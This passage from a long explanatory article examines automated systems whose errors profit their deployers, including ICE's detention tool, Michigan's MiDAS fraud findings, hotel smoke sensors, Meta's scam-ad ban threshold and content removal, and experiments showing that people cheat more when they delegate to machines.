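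The government appealed but withdrew the appeal that October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. In December, the plaintiffs asked the court to enforce its order, and the two sides settled in March 2022. According to the Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, ICE agreed to consider release in every covered case, train its officers, document each assessment and send regular reports to the plaintiffs' lawyers.

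The reports showed that releases remained extremely rare. In March 2025, the plaintiffs told the court that the office had released one person and set no bonds between January 2024 and February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect in New York*. That summer, Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement. He ordered it to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs and extended the monitoring by a day for each day it failed to comply.

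Most of the period Hellerstein examined fell under President Biden, so the practice outlasted the administration that had removed "release" from the software. ICE may have been arresting people with more serious records by then, which could justify some of the detentions. But the settlement required ICE to document its reasons in each case, and Hellerstein found no measurable change in its practices.

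### The tool in 2025 and 2026

ICE was still using the RCA in late 2025. The *Notice of Certificate of Compliance* (2025), a list of detainees that the government filed in court that November, has columns for danger to the public, flight risk and "RCA Final Decision". The headings don't show whether ICE had restored the option to recommend release.

The tool's advice now matters less for many people, because the government has argued that it must detain them whatever their risk. In 2025, ICE issued a memo ending bond hearings for many immigrants, which led to lawsuits across the country (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants*). On April 28, 2026, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected the mandatory detention policy, which applied even to people who had lived in the country for years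 (Montoya-Galvez, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's mandatory ICE detention policy*). Other appeals courts had disagreed, and the conflict could take the question to the Supreme Court (Dinan, 2026, *Appeals court rules against ICE's expansive detention policy*).

The government stated this policy openly, so opponents could challenge it directly. In the earlier New York case, they needed a records lawsuit and six years of data to convince a judge that a policy probably existed. Where courts accept that detention is mandatory, ICE no longer needs a risk recommendation to justify detaining someone.

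## Automated accusations that bring in money: Michigan's benefit-fraud system and hotel smoke sensors

ICE loses money when it wrongly detains someone, but an agency or business that wrongly accuses someone can collect a fine. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of people of benefit fraud, with penalties of up to four times the disputed benefits. Some hotels now charge guests about $500 when a sensor in their room indicates smoking. In both cases the deployer collects the penalty itself, whereas the vendor in Medicare's WISeR pilot gets a share of the savings. In this section, a flag is an accusation, and it is a false positive if the claimant didn't commit fraud or the guest didn't smoke.

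### How silence became fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) followed fixed rules, called "logic trees", rather than learning from data. The agency wrote the rules, and its vendor, FAST Enterprises, programmed them. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained the logic trees in a December 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*.

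MiDAS looked for conflicts between employers' records and what claimants had reported, but it had no way to assess intent, which fraud requires. When it found a conflict, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, which she had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper. If she didn't answer, the rules treated her silence as proof that she had deliberately misled the agency. If she did answer, some multiple-choice options led to the same result, even if she also indicated that she hadn't meant to give false information.

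The agency's method of calculating wages created some of the conflicts. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes Kevin Grifka, who earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before losing his job in February. The agency divided that sum by the 13 weeks in the quarter and concluded that he had earned $723.62 every week, including the weeks when he was unemployed. This method could make anyone who worked for part of a quarter and claimed benefits for the rest look like a fraudster.

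The rules also favoured employers' accounts, according to a lawyer for the claimants. Carmelita Colvin's employer reported that she had quit her cleaning job, which would have made her ineligible for benefits. At a hearing in 2019, the employer admitted relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers. A judge dismissed the case in early 2020, nearly six years after the accusation. By then, a sheriff's office had turned Colvin down for a job because of the accusation.

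### Bills that went to old addresses

The no-reply rule was more harmful because some people never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS searched up to six years of old claims, so it often accused people who no longer dealt with the agency. It posted many questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking, and mailed others to addresses they had left. The new form also left out the earlier warning that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding.

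Claimants had 30 days to appeal a finding, but help was hard to get by phone. Undark cites a state audit that found about 90 percent of more than 260,000 calls in one month of 2014 went unanswered. In 2016, the state's Auditor General also said the agency needed to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

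Claimants sometimes contributed to the problem. Patti Jo Cahoo, who gave the federal lawsuit its name, had chosen electronic notices and admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. Kristen Mendyk hadn't updated her address and conceded that she had misreported her wages, though she said it was a mistake.

The agency demanded $7,095 in benefits from Cahoo, plus a penalty of four times that amount, $28,380. When people didn't pay, it seized their tax refunds and then part of their wages. It took $5,983.71 from Mendyk this way. Grant Bauserman appealed on time against a bill for $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015 anyway, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). That September it declared its findings against him "null and void", and it later returned his money.

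### How many findings were wrong

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that it was wrong 93 percent of the time, covers only the first of the three counts below.

| Cases reviewed | Number reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated findings, reviewed in 2016 | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| Findings with some staff involvement, as of May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 (47.5%) |
| Final count, August 2017 | 62,784 | about 44,000 (70%) |

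The 2016 numbers come from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), which put the total at 53,633 flagged cases. The May count comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The final count of 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people comes from MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017), and the number of reversals comes from the Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017). The total probably grew because the final count included every unappealed case in which the computer played some part. The 85 percent figure in Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) doesn't fit these numbers.

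In reports that MiDAS falsely accused 40,000 people, the figure is a count of people rather than cases. Nearly 40,000 residents had fraud findings reversed, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

If the final count includes all the cases from the 2016 review, the agency reversed about 57 percent of the rest. Staff involvement therefore seems to have reduced the error rate but left it very high. One likely reason is that employees had to apply the same logic trees as the software, so they couldn't correct its rule of treating silence as fraud.

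A reversal doesn't always mean the claimant was innocent. In the May 2017 count, 72 percent of reversals involved wage averaging, which the US Department of Labor had disallowed. The agency reversed those findings unless an employer could supply weekly figures, so some people may have committed fraud that it could no longer prove. In another 5 percent, the agency found it hadn't overpaid the claimant.

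The Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) wrongly attributed the 93 percent figure to the Auditor General. The claimants' lawyers later conceded that they had taken it from news articles. Those articles reported the results of the agency's own review, so the figure is effectively an admission by the deployer.

The 70 percent figure comes from people who never appealed, unlike the overturn rate in the UnitedHealth case. Anyone who studied only the appeals would have missed about 44,000 unsupported accusations.

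### Where the penalties went

The agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. State legislators used $10 million of it to help balance the budget. The agency responded that trained staff now made every fraud finding and that it wanted people to get the benefits they were entitled to.

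The growth doesn't show how much money came from false accusations, because people who had committed fraud also paid penalties. The state refunded $20.8 million, less than a seventh of the fund. A lawyer for the claimants told Michigan Public (2017) that this was "a drop in the bucket". The total was low partly because the agency had often collected nothing. In the May 2017 count, it owed a refund in only 13 percent of the cases it reversed. But an unpaid bill could still do damage, and according to Undark, more than a thousand of the accused filed for bankruptcy.

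### Did anyone choose the errors?

Michigan had good reason to look for fraud. In 2011, the Auditor General estimated that the agency's failures to catch overpayments and fraud had cost taxpayers $260 million (Michigan Public, 2011). The state had also borrowed almost $4 billion from the federal government to pay benefits.

CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". It recommended spreading wages across a period if better information wasn't available, and reducing the number of questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud. But it also recommended clearer forms and a human review of each decision the software proposed. The agency adopted wage spreading and a questionnaire that made a finding of fraud easier to reach, but not the clearer forms or the routine human review.

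This is strong evidence that the agency chose to make more fraud findings. The false findings would count as chosen errors only if managers also expected them and wanted them for the money, and the consultants' advice doesn't show that they did.

There is better evidence that managers tolerated the errors. Stephen Geskey, who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had repeatedly recommended against the fraud logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded". In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that it wasn't clear whether he had warned director Sharon Moffet-Massey, her predecessor or both. Another manager testified that he and Geskey had investigated whether the agency tended to treat every overpayment as fraud, and concluded that it didn't.

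Moffet-Massey took over in April 2014, after the launch. She switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 because, she said, employees had told her that MiDAS was treating problems such as late filing as fraud. Lawson accepted this account, partly because the earliest known letter from the Department of Labor about the practice came a month later. But in *Automated Stategraft*, Kohl quotes a vendor who said the state suggested turning the system off only once it became "a big enough issue in the papers". Kohl, a law professor who has represented claimants, argues that the state knew what MiDAS was doing and let it continue.

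The false findings probably went unexamined at first, since the large reviews began only in 2016. By early 2017, the agency was tolerating them. Its own review had found 93 percent of the automated findings wrong, but that January it still went to court to stop Cahoo's bankruptcy from cancelling her debt. It issued a new decision in her case about a month later, after settling another lawsuit.

### What the courts decided

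In that settlement, the agency agreed to suspend collection and review its past findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) says the agreement made permanent the changes the agency had begun in August 2015. Legislators later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer found, and cut the 400 percent penalty to 100 percent.

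Cahoo and four other claimants sued agency officials and vendors for taking their property without due process. FAST argued that it had only followed the agency's instructions. Lawson quoted an earlier appeals ruling that "MiDAS did not create itself" and refused to dismiss the claims against FAST and CSG on the basis of FAST's argument.

In June 2023, the Sixth Circuit granted immunity to the officials Moffet-Massey and Geskey in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* Evidence showed that the agency had sent the remaining claimants notices months or years before taking any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that such notices were inadequate. The court didn't decide whether the notices were constitutional. The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending.

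Bauserman sued the agency itself in state court. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state for violations of its constitution. The state then agreed to pay $20 million to about 3,000 people, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The settlement averages roughly $6,700 per person before legal fees. Kohl wrote a few months later that the agency was still taking wages from some people who had missed the deadline to appeal.

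The agency has since erred in the other direction, paying more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, according to Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023).

### Hotel smoke sensors

Hotels also have a legitimate reason to penalize smoking, because cleaning a room afterwards can cost hundreds of dollars. Several vendors now sell sensors that monitor the air for smoke and vapour. Hotels using them charge guests from $250 to more than $560 after an alert, according to Consumers' Checkbook, a consumer group.

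One vendor, Wynd Technologies, advertises more than 99 percent accuracy and $2,500 to $5,000 in additional revenue per room per year. If all of it came from $500 fees, a hotel would charge five to ten guests per room every year, though Wynd may also be counting other benefits, such as happier guests. The Boston television station WHDH found other vendors promising hotels "increased revenue". Brent Hayhurst of Curator Hotel & Resort Collection, which has partnered with a sensor company but not yet installed its product, told the station that his group wanted to avoid cleaning costs, not make money from fees.

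Many guests say they have never smoked. The Venetian in Las Vegas charged Darus and Amanda Turner $566.90, and staff told them the sensors were "100% accurate". The Turners took urine tests when they got home, which found no nicotine. The Venetian didn't respond to questions from Consumers' Checkbook. Justin Hasty and his wife had time-stamped photographs showing that they were at a convention when the sensor in their Philadelphia hotel room reported smoking, according to Couch-Friedman (2026), a consumer advocate who took up their case. The hotel refunded their $300.

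Some guests who deny smoking are presumably lying, and complaints can't show how often the sensors are wrong. But hair products may have set off the sensors in several of these cases. In nearly all the disputes Couch-Friedman reviewed, the guests had used such products, often with a hot styling tool. Rest, the vendor in many of those disputes, rejects that explanation in the reports its sensors generate. M Social, a New York hotel that has received similar complaints, says its devices can distinguish smoke from steam and hair spray.

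### When 99 percent accuracy means half the charges are wrong

Suppose 10,000 guests stay at a hotel, 1 percent of them smoke in their rooms, and the sensor is right 99 percent of the time for both smokers and non-smokers. It flags 99 of the 100 smokers and 99 of the 9,900 non-smokers. Half of the accused guests are innocent, and charging those innocent guests $500 each brings in $49,500.

The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how common smoking is. If only one guest in 1,000 smokes, the same sensor produces about ten true alerts and 100 false ones. A manager who hears "99 percent accurate" may assume that an accused guest is 99 percent likely to have smoked, but the probability is 50 percent in the first case and about 9 percent in the second.

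Guests who are wrongly charged are also more profitable than smokers. If the fee is $500 and cleaning costs $300, the hotel keeps $200 from a smoker but all $500 from a non-smoker, whose room needs no extra cleaning. It could lose more than that if the non-smoker never comes back. If the hotel makes $50 a night from her, ten missed nights would cancel out the fee.

Inspecting the room after each alert would catch many of the mistakes. Suppose inspectors confirm 90 percent of the true alerts and wrongly confirm 5 percent of the false ones. The hotel would then charge about 89 smokers and five innocent guests. Its fee income would fall from $99,000 to about $47,000, so it has a financial reason not to inspect.

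Some managers have accepted that rooms need to be inspected. The Kimpton Palladian in Seattle first defended a $500 charge by saying the vendor had confirmed the alert. A new manager later refunded it because nobody had inspected the room, and said a sensor alone shouldn't count as confirmation. Rest told Couch-Friedman that hotels alone decide whether to charge guests, and that it encourages them to use discretion. But its printed report reads, "The data indicates that smoking occurred during this period." Rest can therefore say a charge was the hotel's decision even when the hotel cites Rest's report as proof.

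A hotel that never checks its smoke-sensor alerts doesn't find out which ones are wrong. The Strat in Las Vegas may have gone further, because it charged a second set of guests after it had reason to doubt the sensor. It refunded a couple after Couch-Friedman intervened, then charged a family $566 months later, again without an inspection. It refunded the family too. A Boston hotel that faced similar complaints told WHDH it had stopped using its sensors.

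Guests have had mixed results when they dispute the fees with their banks. The Turners' bank refunded their money. But Couch-Friedman finds that guests nearly always lose when the hotel submits a sensor report, which the bank cannot independently check.

Car-rental companies can also profit from false accusations. In 2025, Hertz began using scanners from the vendor UVeye at some American airports to photograph cars before and after each rental and identify new damage. The car-news site The Drive reported that Hertz billed one customer $440, including $190 in fees, for a one-inch scuff on a wheel. Hertz says the scanners make inspections more precise and transparent. Customers can use the photographs to dispute an error, such as a shadow mistaken for a dent, whereas hotel guests accused of smoking can't go back and test the air. The photographs help less when the scuff is real but the customer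 considers it ordinary wear, because the company decides how small a mark to charge for.

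## Content moderation: Meta's threshold for banning fraudulent advertisers, and the removal of lawful posts

An advertising platform can profit from failing to act against a fraudulent advertiser, unlike a hotel, which can profit from accusing an innocent guest. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns almost all its revenue from ads, including ads for scams. Its software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud, and Meta bans those it flags. A false positive therefore means banning an honest advertiser, and a false negative means letting a fraudster continue. Most of the harm from a false negative falls on the fraudster's victims.

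Platforms can also remove too much. If a law fines them for leaving illegal posts up but not for deleting lawful ones, wrongly deleting a post costs them less than wrongly leaving one up.

### The 95 percent rule

In November 2025, Reuters began publishing a series of articles based on internal Meta documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the articles. According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only if its software estimates the chance of fraud at 95 percent or more. If the estimate is lower but the software still flags the advertiser as a likely scammer, Meta charges that advertiser higher prices.

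By the threshold rule, if the scores are calibrated, a 95 percent threshold means Meta treats wrongly banning one honest advertiser as 19 times worse than missing one fraudster (0.95 / 0.05 = 19). If 1,000 advertisers each have a 90 percent chance of being fraudulent, Meta bans none of them, which spares about 100 honest advertisers and misses about 900 fraudsters.

The true ratio could be lower. If only 80 percent of the advertisers scored at 95 percent are fraudsters, the ratio at the threshold is four to one. The higher prices also lower the ratio, because they penalize advertisers who escape a ban. If they halve the harm a fraudster does, a ban prevents only the remaining half, and a wrongful ban then counts as about 9.5 times worse than leaving a fraudster completely unrestrained.

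Meta bans some advertisers, which it would not do if it considered only its ad revenue. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that Meta does not want scams on its platforms, and nor do users or legitimate advertisers. He said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58 percent in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025.

### Charging suspected fraudsters more

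Advertisers bid against each other for space on Meta's platforms. In 2024, Meta introduced "penalty bids", which require a suspected fraudster to pay more than other advertisers to win. For example, if an honest shop bids $10 and a suspected fraudster must bid at least 50 percent more to beat it, the suspect has to pay at least $15 to win. A suspect willing to pay only $12 loses the auction, but one willing to pay $20 can still win.

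The surcharge therefore reduces the number of scam ads while raising Meta's income from each one that remains. It works best against the least profitable scams, since a fraudster who takes more money from each victim can afford a higher price. Honest advertisers that the software wrongly suspects also pay the surcharge.

Stone said the purpose was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said that in tests, scam reports fell and total ad revenue fell slightly. If so, Meta gave up some money to reduce fraud, which counts against the idea that it designed the penalty to make a profit. But the surcharge also gave Meta an alternative to banning a valuable customer. In 2024, Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices. It raised the company's prices and kept selling it ads. Meta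 says it later cut ties with the company, whose listed headquarters address Reuters found did not exist.

### What the documents say about money

| Item in Meta's documents | Amount |
|---|---|
| Projected 2024 revenue from ads for scams and banned goods | About $16 billion, or 10.1% of the total |
| Yearly revenue from scam ads with clear signs of fraud | About $7 billion |
| Revenue every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk" | $3.5 billion |
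| Fines Meta expected over scam ads | Up to $1 billion |
| Most revenue the team vetting advertisers could cost Meta in the first half of 2025 | 0.15% of the total, or about $135 million |

At $3.5 billion every six months, Meta would earn $1 billion in less than eight weeks. A November 2024 document similarly stated that this revenue almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads." According to the document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation, rather than voluntarily vet advertisers more. Stone denied that this was company policy.

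He also called the 10.1 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He said the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit.

The $135 million limit is about 4 percent of the $3.5 billion. The team could remove more than 4 percent of those ads, because another advertiser usually fills the space when Meta blocks one. If replacement ads recovered 80 percent of the lost revenue, the team could block $675 million worth of ads before it reached the limit. Meta also planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams and other banned ads from 10.1 percent in 2024 to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025. That fall of 2.8 percentage points is more than 18 times the 0.15 percent limit, so Meta must have expected replacement ads, other teams or a looser limit to make up the difference.

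### Protecting honest advertisers or protecting revenue

One innocent explanation for the 95 percent rule is that bans hurt honest businesses badly but barely slow fraudsters down. A small shop that finds most of its customers on Instagram may not survive a wrongful ban, whereas a fraudster can open another account. Rhode Island says in its complaint against Meta that a banned advertiser can return "in the time it takes to provide a new email address or phone number" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*).

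Meta's bans are weak partly because it doesn't check every advertiser's identity. Its staff recognized that doing so would reduce scams, but estimated that it would cost about $2 billion and could reduce Meta's revenue by up to 4.8 percent, or roughly $7.9 billion based on 2024 sales. Stone replied that verification is "not a silver bullet" and that 70 percent of Meta's revenue now comes from advertisers it considers verified.

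The revenue limit is harder to explain as protection for honest advertisers. According to Reuters, the manager in charge noted that it covered lost income from scam ads as well as from harmless ads blocked by mistake. A limit meant to protect honest advertisers would cover only the income lost from harmless ads.

Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes without losing access. Large advertisers run more ads, so they would collect more strikes even if they broke the rules at the same rate as small ones. That could justify a higher limit for them, but 500 strikes are still a lot of evidence against one account.

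The reported documents don't explain why Meta picked 95 percent, so they don't establish that anyone chose that threshold to keep fraudsters' money. There is much stronger evidence that Meta tolerated errors that benefited it. Meta had estimated its income from scams, compared some of that income with the likely fines, and considered how much of it could be lost through enforcement. It was also planning to reduce that income, though only to 5.8 percent of revenue by 2027.

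### What Meta did in China and Taiwan

Meta's handling of Chinese advertisers shows how much the amount of banned advertising depended on its willingness to lose revenue. China bans Facebook but allows Chinese companies to advertise on it to people abroad. Meta's sales to these companies reached more than $18 billion in 2024, and it calculated that about 19 percent came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut that share to 9 percent in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 percent. On 2024 sales, the difference between 9 and 16 percent is worth about $1.3 billion a year.

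One document links the decision to a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck", meaning the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Stone said the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

Meta also gave ads from its largest Chinese agencies extra protection. When Meta's software flagged one of these ads for breaking the rules, the ad stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. In May 2025, staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of prohibited ads in a month, mostly through protected agencies. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, another said no because "the revenue impact is too high." The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the ads. Stone said those figures weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of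 accounts.

Regulators in Taiwan changed Meta's financial incentive by requiring it to verify all advertisers and threatening a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta had estimated that it sold about $342 million a year of ads there that broke its rules, so 1,900 fines would have wiped out that revenue. Staff concluded that leaving Taiwan would be cheaper than disobeying, and Meta complied.

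Taiwan's digital ministry says investment scam ads fell 96 percent under its stricter measures, which included its own scanning system as well as verification. Meta's tests of verification alone found reductions of up to 29 percent in the places that required it. Some of the fraud moved to other countries, where Meta's software showed the blocked ads instead, and the company recovered much of the revenue.

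Regulators can also misjudge how much fraud remains. In Japan, officials checked for scams by searching Meta's public library of ads. Meta's staff worked out which terms people were using, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. Meta later used this method in other countries. Stone said the practice was not misleading because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. But if staff mainly remove ads that appear in regulators' searches, those searches no longer fairly represent the ads that remain.

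### Regulators and courts in 2026

On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had broken the EU's main law on online platforms (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It found that millions of scam ads had generated billions of views in the EU, and that Meta had neither assessed the risk properly nor done enough to reduce it. The Commission wants Meta to use effective ways to identify who is behind its ads, such as verification, and to make scams easier to report. It made no finding that Meta had let the ads run for the money.

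Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million ads and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of worldwide revenue, about $12 billion. That is far more than the $1 billion Meta once expected, and more than a year and a half of its estimated revenue from high-risk scam ads.

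In the United States, Meta's main defense is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. The Ninth Circuit held in *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024) that Section 230 barred claims over scam ads unless they rested on Meta's contract with its users. A lower court let the remaining contract claims continue in September 2025 (Atkins, *Meta Can't Ditch Revived Contract Fight Over Scam Ads*, 2025). Meta has since argued that its terms don't promise the "impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). In June 2026, a federal judge in Baltimore also relied on Section 230 to dismiss a suit over fraudulent real estate ads (MediaPost, *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*, 2026).

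Section 230 may protect Meta less when its own software helps write the ad. When Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, submitted a test ad asking whether people wanted a 10 percent weekly return on their money, Meta's system suggested ten variants, including one that began, "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" In March 2026, a court rejected Meta's Section 230 defense in *Bouck v. Meta* because Meta's AI had allegedly contributed to scam ads for Chinese penny stocks. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) contrasts this with *Suddeth v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs lost after focusing on how Meta's algorithms spread such ads. The *Bouck* court later dismissed that case too, because federal securities law overrode the claims. Two similar suits, over nearly $30 million in losses, failed for the same reason (Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump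 Scam Ads, For Now*).

Public authorities have instead sued Meta over its public statements. The County of Santa Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) alleges that Meta falsely claimed to be fighting scams aggressively while limiting how much revenue enforcement could cost. Rhode Island made similar allegations in October and wants Meta to give up its profits from the ads. Both complaints draw on the Reuters articles, so they add less independent evidence than one might expect from two lawsuits. If the cases reach discovery, the plaintiffs could request the records behind the 95 percent rule.

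### When deleting a lawful post costs nothing

A large enough fine can shift a platform's errors from running scam ads to rejecting honest ones. If an unverified ad earns Meta $1,000 and Taiwan fines it $180,000 for each one that is a scam, Meta loses money on average from any ad with more than a 0.56 percent chance of being a scam. At that threshold, Meta would reject about 179 honest ads to stop one scam. It can avoid this by verifying the advertisers, but platforms have no equally simple way to check whether a post is legal.

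Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, known as NetzDG, required large social networks to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Networks could face fines of up to €50 million. The law set no fine for removing lawful posts, and critics predicted that platforms would delete almost anything users complained about.

The early figures didn't support this. In the first half of 2018, Facebook removed about 21 percent of the posts that users reported under the law, YouTube 27 percent and Twitter 11 percent. William Echikson and Olivia Knodt, in *Germany's NetzDG* (2018), concluded that the law hadn't led platforms to delete posts before assessing them. One likely reason is that the fines were for systematic failures rather than single mistakes, so leaving up one doubtful post carried little risk.

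However, a low removal rate doesn't show how many of the removed posts were lawful. The platforms also checked complaints against their own rules, which prohibit many lawful posts, and a platform worried about fines could make those rules stricter. Facebook's numbers were also incomplete, and in 2019 German authorities fined it €2 million for underreporting complaints.

*Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), a later study by the think tank The Future of Free Speech, examined comments that had disappeared from popular Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden. Legal experts assessed a sample and found that between 87.5 and 99.7 percent were lawful, depending on the country and platform. The study does not show that fear of fines caused the deletions, because comments can also disappear when their authors or the page's owner delete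 them, and platforms have good reasons to remove lawful spam.

Copyright law creates a similar imbalance. In the United States, a platform that promptly removes material after a copyright complaint is generally safe from damages, while one that ignores a valid complaint may have to pay them. YouTube goes further with Content ID, software that compares uploaded videos with copyright owners' files. YouTube reported about 722 million Content ID claims for the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed about 0.5 percent of them and won 60 percent of those disputes, or roughly 2.2 million.

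The 60 percent overturn rate doesn't apply to the 99.5 percent of claims that nobody disputed. Many of those were probably correct, but some uploaders may not have disputed mistaken claims because they feared a formal penalty if they lost. Most claims leave the video online and send its advertising income to the copyright owner, who therefore gains from a mistaken claim that nobody disputes.

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, analyzes a random sample drawn from more than 108 million removal requests, almost all of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4 percent of the requests targeted material that didn't match the copyrighted work at all. Nearly a third were of questionable validity, for example because the material might have been fair use. The 4 percent were clear mistakes, but a court might have upheld many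 of the requests in the larger group.

The EU's Digital Services Act now makes wrongful removal slightly more expensive. Platforms must explain their decisions, consider users' complaints and take part in disputes before independent bodies. In the first half of 2025, these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platforms' decisions in about half of the cases they closed. The rulings aren't binding, but a platform that loses normally pays the fees. By comparison, the fine for failing to control illegal content can reach 6 percent of a platform's worldwide revenue.

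## Experiments on people who let a machine do the cheating

Meta's documents don't explain its 95 percent threshold, and few records from the other cases show a manager asking for wrong decisions, possibly because nobody needed to ask. Telling an engineer to give more weight to savings sounds like an ordinary business goal, even if it leads to the same refusals as dishonestly ordering staff to refuse valid claims. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people cheat more when they can get a machine to do it without explicitly telling it to, and whether others then blame them less. The results are fairly clear on the first question but conflict on the second.

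### Reporting dice through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes 13 experiments. The first two main studies used a standard test of honesty, in which participants saw a die roll on a screen, reported the number and earned one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

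In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

| Method | What the participant had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Report each roll | 95% |
| Rules | State which number the program should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Pick one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
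| Goal | Set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

In the second study, which had 801 participants, everyone outside the no-machine group could choose to use the program or report the rolls themselves. About half of them used the program, whichever method they were offered, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong. Someone writing rules has to state that a one should become a six, whereas someone turning a dial only has to express an interest in profit. Confusion about what the program would do is a less likely explanation, at least for the training data. When the researchers showed the three training sets to a separate group, the most common prediction for each set was correct.

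Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people turning it at random would have counted as cheats 86 percent of the time, about the rate the researchers found. But random choices would have put only 14 percent of people at the maximum-profit end. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the cheats chose that end, which is at least 28 percent of everyone who used the dial. The main results also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported numbers instead of counting cheats.

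The drop from 95 to 75 percent under the rules surprised the researchers. These participants had to write out every lie, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation. Some people seem more willing to cheat through a machine even when they have to tell it exactly how.

### How far the dial resembles a commercial system

Picking training data resembles tuning claims software, where an insurer decides which past settlements to keep in its sample. Setting the dial resembles telling a vendor to increase savings. In a further experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent based on its past reports, much as a deployer might choose between models with different error profiles. Participants preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

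The experiments differ from a business in other ways. Participants knew the right answer for every roll, so any move away from accuracy was a lie. An insurer often doesn't know whether a claim is valid, and it may have good reasons to treat one kind of error as worse than the other. Participants could also gain at most 25 cents by cheating. A larger sum might tempt more people, but it might also make them more careful if they had more to lose.

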